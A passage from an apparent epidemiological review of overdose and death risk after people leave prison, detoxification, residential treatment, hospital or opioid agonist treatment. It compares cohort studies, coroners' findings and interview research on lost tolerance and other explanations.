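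A risk of 1.4% over 24 weeks is high for people who had all started medication. Spread evenly, it is about 1 in 430 every four weeks, close to the 1 in 480 for people in treatment for opiates who left English prisons. It also implies a death rate of about 3,000 per 100,000 person-years, well above the 2,040 that Walley, Lodi and colleagues found among people receiving no care at all. Fentanyl was spreading through Massachusetts in those years, and the later cohort covers more of that period. Walley, Lodi and colleagues also classed a death as on medication only if the person was receiving it that month, whereas Hsu and colleagues followed people who had started a medication whether or not they kept taking it.

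Epocrates' *Buprenorphine-naloxone tied to lower overdose risk vs extended-release naltrexone* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, reports that patients on buprenorphine were more likely to stay on their medication than those on naltrexone, and that overdoses and deaths were more frequent while patients were off medication. People often stop medication because they have already gone back to using, so the return to use may explain both the stopping and some of those overdoses.

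### Leaving residential treatment in Ontario

Residential treatment usually follows detoxification. Clients live on site for several weeks, attend counselling and must not use drugs. Rebić, Hamzat and colleagues (2026), in *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder*, linked the records of Ontario's publicly funded programmes to hospital and coroners' records for 2013 to 2022. They excluded short detoxification stays, so their results cover only residential treatment. After exclusions, they had 9,388 discharges among 7,729 people, with a median stay of 20 days.

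In the first week after discharge, 0.7% of discharges (66 cases) were followed by an opioid poisoning that was fatal or led to a hospital visit. The figure was 0.4% (39 cases) in the second week and ranged from 0 to 0.3% per week for the rest of the year. These counts, like those in the Oregon prison study, exclude non-fatal overdoses that didn't lead to a hospital visit.

The researchers also analysed the first 28 days after each person's first discharge. Of the 7,729 people, 109 (1 in 71) had an opioid poisoning in that period. The risk was 0.8% for people admitted before 2018 and 2.3% for those admitted later, although the share who had a recent OAT prescription at admission had nearly doubled. A more toxic drug supply is the most likely reason for the increase. Men had about twice the risk of women.

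The reason for leaving also mattered:

| Reason for discharge | People | Opioid poisonings within 28 days | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the programme | 4,752 | 41 | 0.9% |
| Left early by choice | 1,631 | 32 | 2.0% |
| Discharged early by the programme | 1,151 | 32 | 2.8% |

The risk for completers was 0.9% (41 of 4,752), as the paper's table shows, but its text misprints this as 0.09%. The misprint would make people who left by choice look more than twenty times as likely to be poisoned as people who finished, when the real ratio is 2.3. It would also make finishing look almost safe, although 1 in 116 completers had a poisoning within four weeks and completers accounted for well over a third of all cases.

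About one client in six had entered treatment because a court, a child protection agency, an employer or their family required it. Their risk of overdose was 2.1%, compared with 1.3% for everyone else, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. Rebić and colleagues compared this result with a Swedish study of compulsory care, in which the risk of dying from external causes, mainly drug poisoning, was 2.6 times as high in the first two weeks after discharge as it was later.

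Programmes also missed a chance to protect people by starting them on OAT before they left. Most clients who arrived on OAT were still receiving it in the week after discharge, but only 3.9% of those who arrived without it had started. In 2023, one in eight programmes still refused anyone taking OAT, and a further quarter of programmes refused people on methadone.

It is unclear whether residential treatment leaves people safer than outpatient treatment. *Association between treatment setting and outcomes among Oregon Medicaid patients* found that, among 3,293 people on public insurance in Oregon, overdose risk was 1.39 times as high in residential as in outpatient treatment, but the confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 2.64, so either setting could be safer. Only 19% of residential patients received medication, compared with 43% of outpatients.

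### Is it more dangerous to finish or to leave early?

In London the deaths were among people who finished treatment, while in Ontario those who left early were at greater risk. A Norwegian cohort had results similar to Ontario's. *Mortality among drug users after discharge from inpatient treatment* followed 276 people from 11 inpatient facilities for eight years. Six of them (1 in 46) died in the first four weeks, all of opiate overdoses and all after dropping out. The death rate in those weeks was almost 16 times as high as in the rest of the follow-up. The evidence that dropouts were at greater risk is weaker than it may seem, because long residential programmes commonly lose 60–70% of their clients before the end. If two thirds of the Norwegian cohort dropped out and were at no greater risk than the rest, all six deaths would still be among dropouts about 9% of the time.

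Rebić and colleagues report a similar pattern in Texas, where the rate of drug-related deaths was 560 per 100,000 person-years in the first 28 days after residential treatment, about twice the later rate. People who had completed a treatment service were less likely to die in those weeks than people who had not.

Differences in what people were leaving explain much of the conflict between the London and Ontario findings. In London, the 43 patients in the "still tolerant" group left partway through detoxification, with much of their tolerance intact. Most of Ontario's early leavers had probably already lost theirs, because they had entered a programme that required abstinence, many of them straight from a detoxification unit, and spent days or weeks there. Leaving early did not restore their tolerance, and it may have been a sign that they were about to use drugs or already had. Programmes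 often expel people for using drugs, which could be why the risk was highest among those the programme discharged.

The chance of a fatal overdose soon after discharge is roughly the chance that someone uses multiplied by the chance that using kills them. Invented figures show how both findings could be true:

| Who | Uses within a month | Dies if they use | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves during detoxification | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
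| Completes detoxification | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Leaves residential treatment early | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Completes residential treatment | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |

Finishing detoxification raises the risk in this example because it removes tolerance, and finishing residential treatment lowers it because fewer people use afterwards.

The London results only partly fit this account. The 57 patients who finished detoxification but left the programme early had also lost much of their tolerance, so their risk should have resembled that of Ontario's early leavers, yet none of them died of an overdose. But with only 57 people, the true risk could have been as high as 6%. The outcomes also differed, since the Ontario study counted poisonings over 28 days, most of them presumably not fatal, while the London study counted deaths over four months.

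The Ontario finding is based on far more cases and should be given more weight for people leaving residential treatment. The study excluded detoxification, so it can't show whether people who complete detoxification are in more danger than those who abandon it. The London study provides the most direct evidence here on that question, but its three deaths are too few to answer it. It would be wrong to tell anyone that leaving early made them safer or that finishing put them out of danger.

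Whether overdose risk is higher after detoxification or after residential treatment may also depend on the length of follow-up. Rebić and colleagues reported that in New York City, the risk of a drug-related death in the first 14 days was 70% lower after supervised withdrawal than after residential treatment. In the Massachusetts cohort on inpatient care, there were far fewer overdoses after further inpatient care than after detoxification alone, but those rates cover months or years. A longer stay could leave people with less tolerance at discharge and still help more of them stop using in the long run.

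### Why New South Wales shows no peak

Havard, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment*, compared death rates during and after nine kinds of treatment in New South Wales between 2012 and 2018. For people who received withdrawal management for opioids, the rate was 1,080 per 100,000 person-years during treatment and 1,200 afterwards. These rates did not differ markedly, which seems to contradict the idea that a dangerous period follows detoxification.

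The first of those rates is based on five deaths, and the true figure could be anywhere from 350 to 2,510. The second is based on 71 deaths that occurred up to several years after treatment, so a short peak would hardly raise it. If the death rate were four times as high as usual for four weeks and researchers followed each person for three years, the peak would raise the three-year average by only about 8%.

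Havard and colleagues counted deaths on the day after discharge as deaths during treatment, because a clinic may close a patient's file after a death and record the last visit as the end of treatment. Prisons sometimes record a death in custody as a release in much the same way. The rule is sensible for a clinic that people visit every week, but for detoxification it may misclassify deaths on the first day at home as deaths during treatment. Results were mostly similar when the researchers used a window of zero or seven days instead of one.

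Another problem with the "after" column is that the state's dataset covered only about a third of OAT. Some people recorded as out of treatment were therefore taking methadone or buprenorphine, which would lower the death rate after detoxification. Havard and colleagues advise caution about all their opioid results for this reason. The study gives a fair idea of how many people die in the years after withdrawal management, about 1 in 80 each year, but it doesn't show whether the death rate is higher in the first weeks.

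### Scottish patients leaving hospital

A stay in a general hospital can also interrupt someone's drug use, whatever the reason for admission. *Drugs-Related Death Soon after Hospital-Discharge among Drug Treatment Clients in Scotland* (White, Bird and colleagues, 2015) linked hospital and death records for 98,388 people who had registered for treatment for opioid or other drug use. Unlike the Australian research, it divided the time after discharge into short periods.

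| Time since leaving hospital | Drug-related deaths per 100,000 person-years, 1996–2006 | Drug-related deaths per 100,000 person-years, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 28 days | 2,460 | 2,250 |
| 29–90 days | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 91 days to one year | 830 | 860 |
| More than one year | 420 | 390 |
| Never admitted | 180 | 120 |

The peak was almost the same in both periods. Between 2006 and 2010, 125 people died within 28 days of leaving hospital, or about one for every 630 hospital stays. After adjustment, the risk in those 28 days was 15 times that of people who had never been admitted. As with release from prison, it is more informative to compare the first weeks after discharge with the months that follow. The rate in the first 28 days was about 1.9 times the rate over the next two months.

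Lost tolerance may not be the main reason for this peak. If it were, risk should be higher after longer stays, but White and colleagues found no difference between stays of up to one day and stays of two days or more. The comparison is crude because the longer group combines people who stayed for two days with people who stayed for months, and some patients may have received methadone on the ward. Still, people who went home within a day also had a raised risk, and one night in hospital is too short for much tolerance to fade. A better explanation for them is that whatever brought them to hospital, such as an overdose, an infection or a bad spell of drinking, was still going on when they left.

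A history of injecting was a better marker of risk than the discharge diagnosis. In the 28 days after discharge, people who had ever injected died of drug-related causes at a rate of 3,170 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 1,290 for those with no record of injecting. Over the whole study, people who had injected accounted for 222 of the 290 deaths in those 28 days, while the three most common discharge diagnoses among those who died covered only 150.

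## Cohort studies of overdose after stopping methadone or buprenorphine

Prisons and hospitals record the day a person leaves, but opioid agonist treatment (OAT) often has no clear end date. A patient stops collecting doses, and the treatment is considered over only after several missed doses in a row. Researchers therefore use pharmacy or clinic records to divide each patient's follow-up into time in treatment and time out of it, then compare the death rates for the two periods across all patients. One person can move between the two several times. Everyone in the comparison has entered treatment at least once, which avoids comparing patients with people who never sought help. But patients don't leave at random, and their reasons for leaving may also affect their risk of death.

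### Death rates in and out of treatment

*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 cohorts from high-income countries, covering 122,885 people on methadone and 15,831 on buprenorphine. It excluded studies of people in prison or recently released. For methadone, the death rate from all causes was 11.3 per 1,000 person-years in treatment and 36.1 out of it, a ratio of 3.2. The rates of fatal overdose were 2.6 and 12.7, a ratio of 4.8. For buprenorphine, the all-cause rates in three cohorts were 4.3 in treatment and 9.5 out of it.

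Some of the cohorts also reported deaths by time since starting or stopping.

| Period | Methadone, deaths per 100,000 person-years | Buprenorphine, deaths per 100,000 person-years | Methadone, risk of death over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four weeks of treatment | 1,140 | 450 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Rest of treatment | 580 | 450 | 1 in 2,200 |
| First four weeks after stopping | 3,210 | 3,200 | 1 in 410 |
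| Later time out of treatment | 1,350 | 1,090 | 1 in 970 |

The overall methadone rate out of treatment, 3,610, is higher than both rates it should combine. This is possible because the table uses only five methadone cohorts, all recent, and leaves out one very high-risk group of people with HIV who injected drugs. The buprenorphine column comes from two cohorts, and nearly all of its data are Australian.

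A four-week risk of 1 in 410 is close to the 1 in 480 for people in treatment for opiates who left English prisons. The risk is higher among people who are already ill. *Opioid agonist treatment and risk of death or rehospitalization* followed 8,943 people in New South Wales who had been in hospital with infections from injecting. Their estimated risk of death at 30 days was 1.2% out of treatment and 0.3% in treatment.

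*Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) pooled 36 cohorts with nearly 750,000 people. The death rate was six times the in-treatment rate in the first four weeks after stopping, and 1.8 times the in-treatment rate in later time out of treatment. Dividing these ratios gives a death rate about 3.3 times as high in the first four weeks as in the later period.

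These are deaths from every cause, and how far overdoses explain the peak is less clear from the pooled data. In the three methadone cohorts that gave Sordo and colleagues the necessary detail, the overdose death rate was 420 in the first four weeks after stopping and 340 later, a small difference. The peak is much clearer in linked records from New South Wales. After adjustment for age, sex, calendar year, and recent illness and imprisonment, fatal overdose was 12.8 times as frequent in the first four weeks out of treatment as in treatment after its first month (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 16.4). This is about twice the ratio that Santo and colleagues found, partly because all-cause totals include deaths from cancer and heart disease, which stopping treatment should affect much less.

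To get a rough absolute risk, the ratio can be applied to the overdose death rate of 200 per 100,000 person-years that Sordo and colleagues report after the first month of methadone:

200 × 12.8 × 28 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 196 per 100,000 people

That is about 1 in 510 over four weeks. The rate and the ratio come from different groups of patients, so the true figure for either group could be quite different.

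### Canadian evidence from the fentanyl years

Pearce, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid agonist treatment and risk of mortality*, followed 55,347 people in British Columbia who received OAT between 1996 and 2018. In the week after stopping methadone, they died of drug-related causes at a rate of 5,530 per 100,000 person-years, or about one death for every 940 people who stopped. After buprenorphine the rate was 2,330, or about 1 in 2,200. (The paper's introduction misprints a rate from Sordo and colleagues as 32 deaths per 100,000 person-years instead of per 1,000, which makes stopping look a hundred times safer than it was.)

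Fentanyl widened the gap in death rates between people in treatment and people out of it. Before it reached the province, the adjusted death rate was 2.1 times as high out of treatment as in it. After the province declared an emergency in 2016, it was 3.4 times as high. Deaths rose among people out of treatment and stayed level among those in it. *Cohort Profile*, a description of Scotland's linked treatment records, reports that mortality there rose in both groups, although it was on average 70% lower among people in treatment.

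The first-week figures from British Columbia depend heavily on how researchers handle short gaps. Pearce and colleagues ended a methadone episode only after at least five days without a dose. A patient who missed three days therefore counted as in treatment if they came back, but as out of treatment if they died. This inflates the death rate just after stopping, because it includes deaths during short gaps but leaves out the time survivors spent in such gaps. When the researchers counted those deaths as in treatment, the overall ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.6. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, since some of the people who died had left treatment for good.

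*Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (Kleinman, Larney and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,941 people in Ontario who started methadone with 2,941 who started buprenorphine, all of whom had been to an emergency department with an overdose in the previous year. Of the 5,182 people who stopped treatment, 52 (1.0%) overdosed and 14 (0.3%) died between the second and fifth day after their last dose. Over the whole year, 6.4% of the cohort died, an average of 0.07% every four days, so the death rate in the days after the last dose was about four times the average.

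The estimate is based on only 14 deaths, so allowing for chance alone, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 680 to 1 in 220. The calculation also leaves out patients who missed two or three days and returned unharmed, so it overstates the danger of a short gap. Most people on OAT haven't overdosed in the past year, and their risk is presumably lower.

### Short treatment, abrupt endings

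Many patients reach this period within weeks of starting. Kleinman and Kurdyak (2025), in *Duration of Methadone and Buprenorphine-Naloxone Treatment*, studied 72,717 people in Ontario who were new to OAT or had gone a year without it. The median time to stopping methadone fell from 193 days among those who started in 2014–2016 to 86 days among those who started in 2020–2022. For buprenorphine, it fell from 51 days to 38. The overdose survivors whom Kleinman and colleagues followed stopped treatment even sooner, after a median of 25 days on methadone and 16 on buprenorphine, and about 88% had stopped their first medication within a year.

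These medians are based on treating five days without medication as stopping. With a 14-day cut-off, the median time on methadone fell from 370 days to 152. The decline is just as steep, but the durations are nearly twice as long because many patients miss a week or so and then resume. Fentanyl spread through Ontario over the same years, and some patients who use it report that standard treatment no longer prevents withdrawal. The timing is consistent with fentanyl causing the decline but doesn't prove it. Leaving out people who started treatment around the beginning of the pandemic made little difference.

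How people leave treatment matters too. *Retention in Opioid Agonist Therapy Among First Nations People* (Holton, Hamzat and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Chiefs of Ontario, examined 17,880 courses of treatment. The median course lasted 71 days on methadone and 42 on buprenorphine. Only 5.1% of methadone courses and 8.8% of buprenorphine courses ended with a taper, a gradual lowering of the dose. The researchers counted a taper only if the last prescription was for a very low dose, so they would have missed people who left partway through one. Even so, most courses probably ended abruptly, which leaves a person in withdrawal, and illicit opioids are often the quickest relief.

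Some people stop treatment without choosing to. Half of the First Nations patients starting buprenorphine lived more than 240 km from their prescriber, and the study describes few pharmacies and long journeys in remote communities.

### The first weeks of methadone, and missed doses

The 7,476 people in the First Nations study averaged more than two courses of treatment each. Each time people restart methadone, they again face the higher risk of the first four weeks, when Santo and colleagues found the death rate was about twice as high as later in treatment. They found no such increase for buprenorphine. Sordo and colleagues modelled mortality on methadone over time and estimated that it fell from 3,740 deaths per 100,000 person-years at the start of treatment to 640 by the end of the fourth week.

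Much of the danger comes from methadone building up in the body. Sordo and colleagues cite an average half-life of 22 hours, so about 47% of a dose is still in the body a day later. If a patient takes the same dose every day, the amount in the body is 1.47 times as high just after the second dose as it was just after the first, and 1.69 times as high just after the third. It levels off at nearly 1.9 times. A dose that seemed too weak on Monday can therefore be too strong by Thursday, even though nobody has raised it. People who clear methadone slowly accumulate more. Many new patients are also still using heroin or fentanyl, or taking sedatives. Buprenorphine is safer at this stage because its effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises.

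Even so, starting methadone is no more dangerous than staying out of treatment. In British Columbia, the drug-related death rate in the first week of methadone was 700 per 100,000 person-years, or about one death for every 7,500 people who started. The rate was 880 across all time out of treatment, and in the week after stopping methadone it was nearly eight times the rate in the first week of taking it. In the New South Wales records, non-fatal opioid overdoses were 3.1 times as frequent at the start of treatment as later, but there was no matching rise in fatal ones.

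Missed doses combine the risks of stopping and starting. Tolerance falls during the gap, but the prescription is still for the old dose, and some patients have take-home bottles left over. If they go straight back to that dose, it may be more than their body can now handle, and the drug then accumulates again. Holton and colleagues treat a gap of 14 days as long enough to require a formal restart, and the British guidance mentioned earlier calls for a reassessment after five days. Patients can't judge a safe dose by how high they feel, so they need a clinician, who will ask how many doses they missed and what else they took during the gap. Someone who used heroin throughout will have kept more tolerance than someone who used nothing.

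### When the trouble starts before the dropout

Suppose a woman on methadone loses her flat, starts using fentanyl every day, stops going to the clinic and dies two weeks later. Her death appears in the records as one soon after the end of treatment, but her life was getting worse while she was still a patient. The worsening that led to her death also led her to drop out, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. This makes little difference for recognising who is in danger, because a person who has just stopped treatment is at high risk whatever the reason, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many deaths staying in treatment would prevent.

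There is good evidence that this happens. Cui, Karamouzian and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Longitudinal Substance Use Patterns*, interviewed 1,445 people on OAT in Vancouver every six months. Those who regularly used both illicit opioids and stimulants were more likely to have left treatment by a later interview. People who combined opioids with cocaine or crack left at 1.56 times the rate of people who mainly used crack, and those who combined opioids with methamphetamine left at 1.75 times that rate. Interviewers had asked about drug use before people left treatment, so leaving cannot have caused the use they reported. In the First Nations study, people who had overdosed or been in hospital shortly before starting methadone also left sooner.

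Other clues come from deaths that OAT should not affect much. Santo and colleagues found that cancer deaths were 28% less frequent during treatment than outside it. Methadone does not treat cancer, so this difference probably reflects who stays in treatment, or the general medical care patients receive there. Havard and colleagues found a similar pattern among people in New South Wales who received counselling for opioid problems. Their death rate was 430 per 100,000 person-years during counselling and 1,070 afterwards, although counselling does not maintain tolerance. The rate during counselling is based on only eight deaths.

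Suicide also rises after treatment ends. The Hospitalist reports on an English cohort in which self-harm was 2.6 times as frequent in the first four weeks after stopping as during stable treatment, and suicide 4.7 times, with a wide margin of error. Lost tolerance cannot explain the self-harm. The person may have been in crisis before leaving, or withdrawal and the loss of regular contact with staff may have caused one.

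Researchers can adjust for differences between patients, and in the studies Sordo and colleagues reviewed, doing so left the ratios unchanged or made them larger. But the researchers in those studies had mostly measured the differences at the start of follow-up, so the adjustment would not account for a patient who was stable on entering treatment but homeless a year later. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of reviews, rated the certainty of the pooled mortality comparison "very low".

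Updating the measurements every month is better, but drug use is then hard to adjust for in an ordinary regression, because it affects whether someone stays in treatment and is itself affected by treatment. Adjusting for current drug use would remove part of the benefit of treatment from the estimate, while leaving it out would bring the bias back. A marginal structural model avoids this by using weights similar to those of Hsu and colleagues, but recalculated every month, to give more weight to people whose treatment status that month was unexpected given their history up to then.

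*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Buprenorphine-Naloxone on Opioid Overdose and Death* (Sun, Katenka and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to insurance claims for 58,835 Americans with opioid use disorder. In months with buprenorphine, the rate of overdose was 34% lower and the rate of death 76% lower. The overdose figure is more believable. Treatment should prevent overdoses more than other deaths, so the larger effect on deaths suggests that the groups still differed in some way besides treatment. The reduction in deaths shrank to 55% when the researchers changed their rule for when a patient had dropped out of the data.

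Sun and colleagues also calculated that an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of about 7.8 to explain the result for deaths. However, the same formula gives only 2.0 for the weaker end of their confidence interval. Homelessness or illicit drug use could plausibly have links that strong, and neither is recorded in insurance claims. The patients were also unusual for this literature, as their average age was 51 and 79% had chronic pain.

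Another approach is to study people who lose treatment for reasons outside their control. HMP Global Learning Network's *Health Plan Disenrollment After MOUD Initiation Tied to Higher Mortality* (2026) describes a study of 20,011 Americans who started buprenorphine or naltrexone, about a third of whom left their health plan within two years. Compared with patients who kept both their plan and their medication, those who left the plan had 4.3 times the risk of death, and those who kept the plan but were not taking medication had 4.2 times the risk. If personal decline fully explained the higher risk, one might expect patients who kept the plan but were not taking medication to fare much worse than those who left. But people often lose insurance because they have lost a job, which is itself a sign of trouble, and some may have continued treatment elsewhere.

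Staying in treatment therefore probably does reduce risk, particularly of overdose, which fits the experiments in which buprenorphine protected people's breathing against fentanyl. If Sun and colleagues' estimate is right, being out of treatment multiplies the overdose rate by about 1.5. This is far less than the unadjusted ratio of 4.8 for methadone, though the two studies cover different drugs and populations. Sun and colleagues did not analyse the first four weeks after stopping separately, so their results can't be used to estimate how much of the 12.8-fold peak comes from stopping itself.

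In 2023 Mexico's main methadone plant closed, and patients in Tijuana lost treatment however well they were doing. This was closer to an experiment that assigns patients to stop treatment, which would be unethical to run. *A qualitative exploration of the downstream impact of a sustained disruption* reports interviews with 20 of these patients, who described returning to the illicit market to manage withdrawal and cravings. The study did not count deaths. Linking the clinics' patient lists to death records could show how many people died after losing treatment.

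## What death investigations and interviews show about the first days

Death investigations and interviews can show some of what linked records leave out, such as what people did, knew and intended. Neither can measure how common anything is among everyone released, because investigations cover only those who died and interviews only those who survived.

### 137 deaths in England and Wales

The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Post-release death investigations 2* (2024) covers 137 deaths that its staff began investigating between September 2021 and the end of 2023. The Ombudsman does not investigate homicides. All but one of the deaths happened within 14 days of release. Drug-related causes killed 83 people, 21 killed themselves, and 20 died of natural causes. Just over half of the 137 died within four days of release, about 50 of them from drug-related causes.

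Twenty of the 83 drug-related deaths came within one day of release. The ombudsman found two on the day of release and 18 on the following day, which would have had five or six if the 83 deaths had been spread evenly over the fortnight. This differs from the first-day spike that MARIC put down largely to a coding error, because MARIC's suspect deaths were on the day of release itself. MARIC's main analysis includes the following day. The count for the day of release may be low partly because it covers only part of a day, and someone who uses drugs that evening may die after midnight.

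The ombudsman had reports on 105 of the people who died and found that 34 (32%) had left prison homeless, compared with about 14% of everyone released. On these figures, people released homeless died at nearly three times the rate of others. Housing can't account for the whole difference, because people who use heroin are more likely both to be homeless and to die.

Prisons had not offered a naloxone kit in 49% of the 76 deaths with information about it. In another 38%, or about 29 deaths, the person had accepted a kit, though not all of these deaths were from opioids.

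Two men in the case histories died of overdoses the day after release, although both had been warned about the risk. Mr C, who died of a heroin overdose, had come off methadone in prison ahead of schedule and declined further help. His therapist had told him about the danger of overdose after release. The prison had not offered him naloxone because he had completed detoxification and was not in contact with its drug service. Staff warned Mr F that his tolerance had dropped, and probation officers expected homelessness to lead him back to drugs, but the council did not find him anywhere to live. The ombudsman chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often warnings fail.

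### What coroners found

Roberts, Strang and Copeland (2026), in *Characteristics of deaths due to drug‐related causes*, read coroners' files on 597 people in the United Kingdom who died between 1997 and 2025, soon after leaving prison. Opioids contributed to 91% of the deaths and heroin to 78%. Coroners attributed 60% of the deaths to more than one drug. The files gave the time since release for 309 people.

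| Finding | Died within two days (140 people) | Two days to a week (81 people) | A week to a month (88 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any opioid | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| More than one drug | 60% | 62% | 55% |
| A benzodiazepine | 19% | 27% | 18% |
| Alcohol | 26% | 17% | 16% |
| Intentional poisoning | 1 death | 2 deaths | 1 death |

The files probably overrepresent deaths soon after release, because a coroner has more reason to mention prison when someone died the day after leaving it. Of the deaths with a known interval, 72% came within a week, whereas in the English linked records 55% of the drug-related deaths in the first four weeks came that early. *Sensitivity of a national coronial database for monitoring unnatural deaths among ex-prisoners* found a similar bias in Australia. A search of coroners' files there missed most deaths of former prisoners, and the ones it found were disproportionately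 drug deaths in the first four weeks.

### Did people know that their tolerance had fallen?

For *Return to drug use and overdose after release from prison*, Binswanger, Nowels and colleagues (2012) interviewed 29 people in person in Denver, on average six weeks after release. Most were aware of the risk of overdose after release. Sixteen had witnessed or heard of an overdose soon after someone's release, and three had overdosed themselves after an earlier release. Yet one of their most common explanations for overdoses was that people don't realise their tolerance has dropped.

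For *Expected to happen*, researchers interviewed 38 people who had received addiction medication in Massachusetts jails, by phone and typically about seven weeks after release. The vast majority named lost tolerance as a major cause of overdose. One had started medication only two or three days before release, then used drugs when they got out and overdosed.

Not everyone who had been in custody had lost tolerance. For *Substance use and overdose risk* (McCaughran-Contreras, Fernando and colleagues, 2021), people with their own experience of drug use interviewed 22 others in British Columbia, 13 of whom had been in custody. Most of the 13 thought custody had raised their overdose risk, but some had kept using inside and saw little effect, and a few thought detoxification or methadone in custody had made them safer.

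Knowing about tolerance didn't always change what people did. Kesten and colleagues interviewed 20 people in Bristol who had returned to heroin after at least two weeks without opioids. About half said they started with less than before to test their reaction, but soon went back to their old amounts. Others used their old amount straight away. One person overdosed about an hour after drug workers had advised caution. They had understood the advice, but recalled, "psychologically I thought I'm the same", and had also assumed that the heroin was weak.

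These samples probably overstate how well people understand the risk. Nearly all the Massachusetts interviewees and 17 of the 20 in Bristol were taking methadone, buprenorphine or, in one case, naltrexone, so they were in contact with services that give out warnings. There is less evidence about people leaving detoxification. Researchers in England interviewed patients immediately after detoxification and again twelve weeks later, but *Inpatient detoxification for alcohol and other drug use* reports only what they said about staff.

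Understanding of overdose was much poorer in South Africa. *Knowledge and experiences of overdose among formerly incarcerated people living with HIV* (Bhoora, An and colleagues, 2026) draws on 59 interviews with 23 people over about six months. All of them used the word "overdose", but many weren't sure what it meant. They mentioned collapsing, vomiting or foaming at the mouth more often than slow or stopped breathing. But one woman explained clearly that someone just out of prison could overdose on an amount they used to take.

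### Why they used again, and who was there

Some people had been looking forward to using. A woman in British Columbia went from the courthouse to a family friend for money, then to a dealer. Others had not planned to use, but found drugs wherever they could afford to stay. A man in Denver said people offered him cocaine 50 times before he reached the shelter door. Interviewees in Denver also spoke of frustration, lack of money and wanting to "numb out". The patients in Tijuana who lost their methadone often used because of withdrawal.

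Returning to use is common even among people who mean to stop. Fox, Maradiaga and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 former prisoners for *Release from incarceration, relapse to opioid use*. They report that nearly three-quarters of American heroin users return to heroin within three months of release.

The interviews give little direct evidence on whether people were alone when they overdosed. One participant in Massachusetts said that using alone was the biggest reason for overdoses. Joudrey and colleagues cite an estimate that 68% of people who died of heroin overdoses in San Francisco in the late 1990s were alone. Trying to avoid drugs can also isolate someone. One person in Denver kept away from everybody because the whole family used.

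Living with other people does not guarantee help. *Understanding drug-related mortality in released prisoners* (Andrews and Kinner, 2012) examined coroners' records of 175 accidental drug deaths among former prisoners in Australia. Two-thirds died in a home, but the records described only 16% as living alone. The people they lived with may have been out, asleep or in the next room. The records rarely gave the date of release, so these deaths could have occurred long afterwards.

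Bystanders may also not know what to do, or may be afraid to act. In South Africa, one man survived because his family heard him fall in his bedroom and called an ambulance. Another man's sister threw water at him, then went to bed in another room and locked the door. Several interviewees would not touch someone who had collapsed or call for help, because they feared the police would blame them for a death.

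### A death three weeks after a rapid taper

Chang and colleagues describe a 28-year-old man in Vancouver who died after detoxification, a case that shows how hard it is to trace one death to one cause. He had been through detoxification many times. Two months before his last admission, he had taken methadone for two weeks and then stopped abruptly. The unit gave him buprenorphine for withdrawal and tapered him off it within days. Three weeks later, a bystander found him with a needle in his arm.

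Chang and colleagues argue that he should have stayed on medication, because people commonly start using again after a rapid taper. Later research on people leaving long-term treatment also supports caution about fast tapers. In *Prescribing Characteristics Associated With Opioid Overdose Following Buprenorphine Taper*, Bozinoff, Men and colleagues (2022) found fewer overdoses with slower tapers among 5,774 people. Castro, in *Discontinuation of Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder*, recommends close follow-up after the medication is stopped.

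But the case report doesn't establish that lost tolerance killed this man. It gives no information about his drug use between discharge and the overdose, and if he had resumed daily heroin use right away, he could have regained much of his tolerance by then. He also had a serious mental illness and no stable housing. The report mentions no test for fentanyl, which was already widespread in British Columbia when the report was published.

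### Lost tolerance and the other explanations

Lost tolerance explains the evidence best, but it doesn't by itself predict a peak in deaths just after release. Someone who has not used for three weeks after leaving prison has no more tolerance than on the first evening. Release also increases the opportunity to use. If many people use within hours, their most dangerous doses will fall in the same few days, and the survivors who carry on using will start to regain tolerance. Anyone who waits will face that danger on the day they first use.

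Two findings are consistent with lost tolerance being the main cause of these deaths. Opioids were involved in 91% of the British deaths, and people who left English prisons on OAT, which maintains tolerance, had about half the risk of those who did not. But investigators can rarely confirm lost tolerance in a particular case. *Significance of Metabolite Ratios in the Interpretation of Segmental Hair Testing Results* explains that blood and tissue samples contain no measure of tolerance, and that only hair can indicate whether someone had been using regularly.

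The early peak in deaths after release doesn't depend on fentanyl or nitazenes. In the files that Roberts and colleagues read, about two-thirds of the people known to have died within two days of release died between 2001 and 2010, when heroin still dominated the British market. A drug supply that has recently become stronger or less predictable probably does add to the deaths, and Joudrey and colleagues suggest that people may have to buy from unfamiliar sellers after release.

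Mixing drugs doesn't explain why so many people die in the first days after prison, because those deaths don't involve more combinations than later ones. Alcohol is a possible exception, at 26% of deaths in the first two days against about 17% later. This might reflect celebrations, or it could be chance, since the study compared many substances. *A scoping review of factors that influence opioid overdose prevention* describes a Swedish study of 180 opioid deaths in which more than 80% involved sedatives, although only 28% of the people had been in contact with the prison and probation service in their last year. Mixing is therefore common well beyond the first days after prison.

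Using alone makes any overdose more likely to be fatal, but it could explain the peak only if people used alone more often in the first days than later. None of these studies measured that. Homelessness gives people a reason to use on the first night and puts them near others who are using. It explains less well why deaths fall so quickly, unless many people find housing within weeks. Also, most of the people whose deaths the ombudsman reviewed had somewhere to stay.

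Despair should raise suicides by any method, including those that don't involve drugs, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Mortality After Prison Release in England and Wales, 2019-2022*, Slade, Justice and colleagues studied the same 1,511 deaths as Shorter and colleagues and found that suicides, violent deaths and drug poisonings all peaked in the first week. Lost tolerance can't explain the peak in violent deaths. MARIC, which covered far more deaths, found a first-week peak only for poisoning, but its main analysis left out the day of release. One man in the ombudsman's bulletin killed himself on the day he was released, after a community mental health team had declined to take him on.

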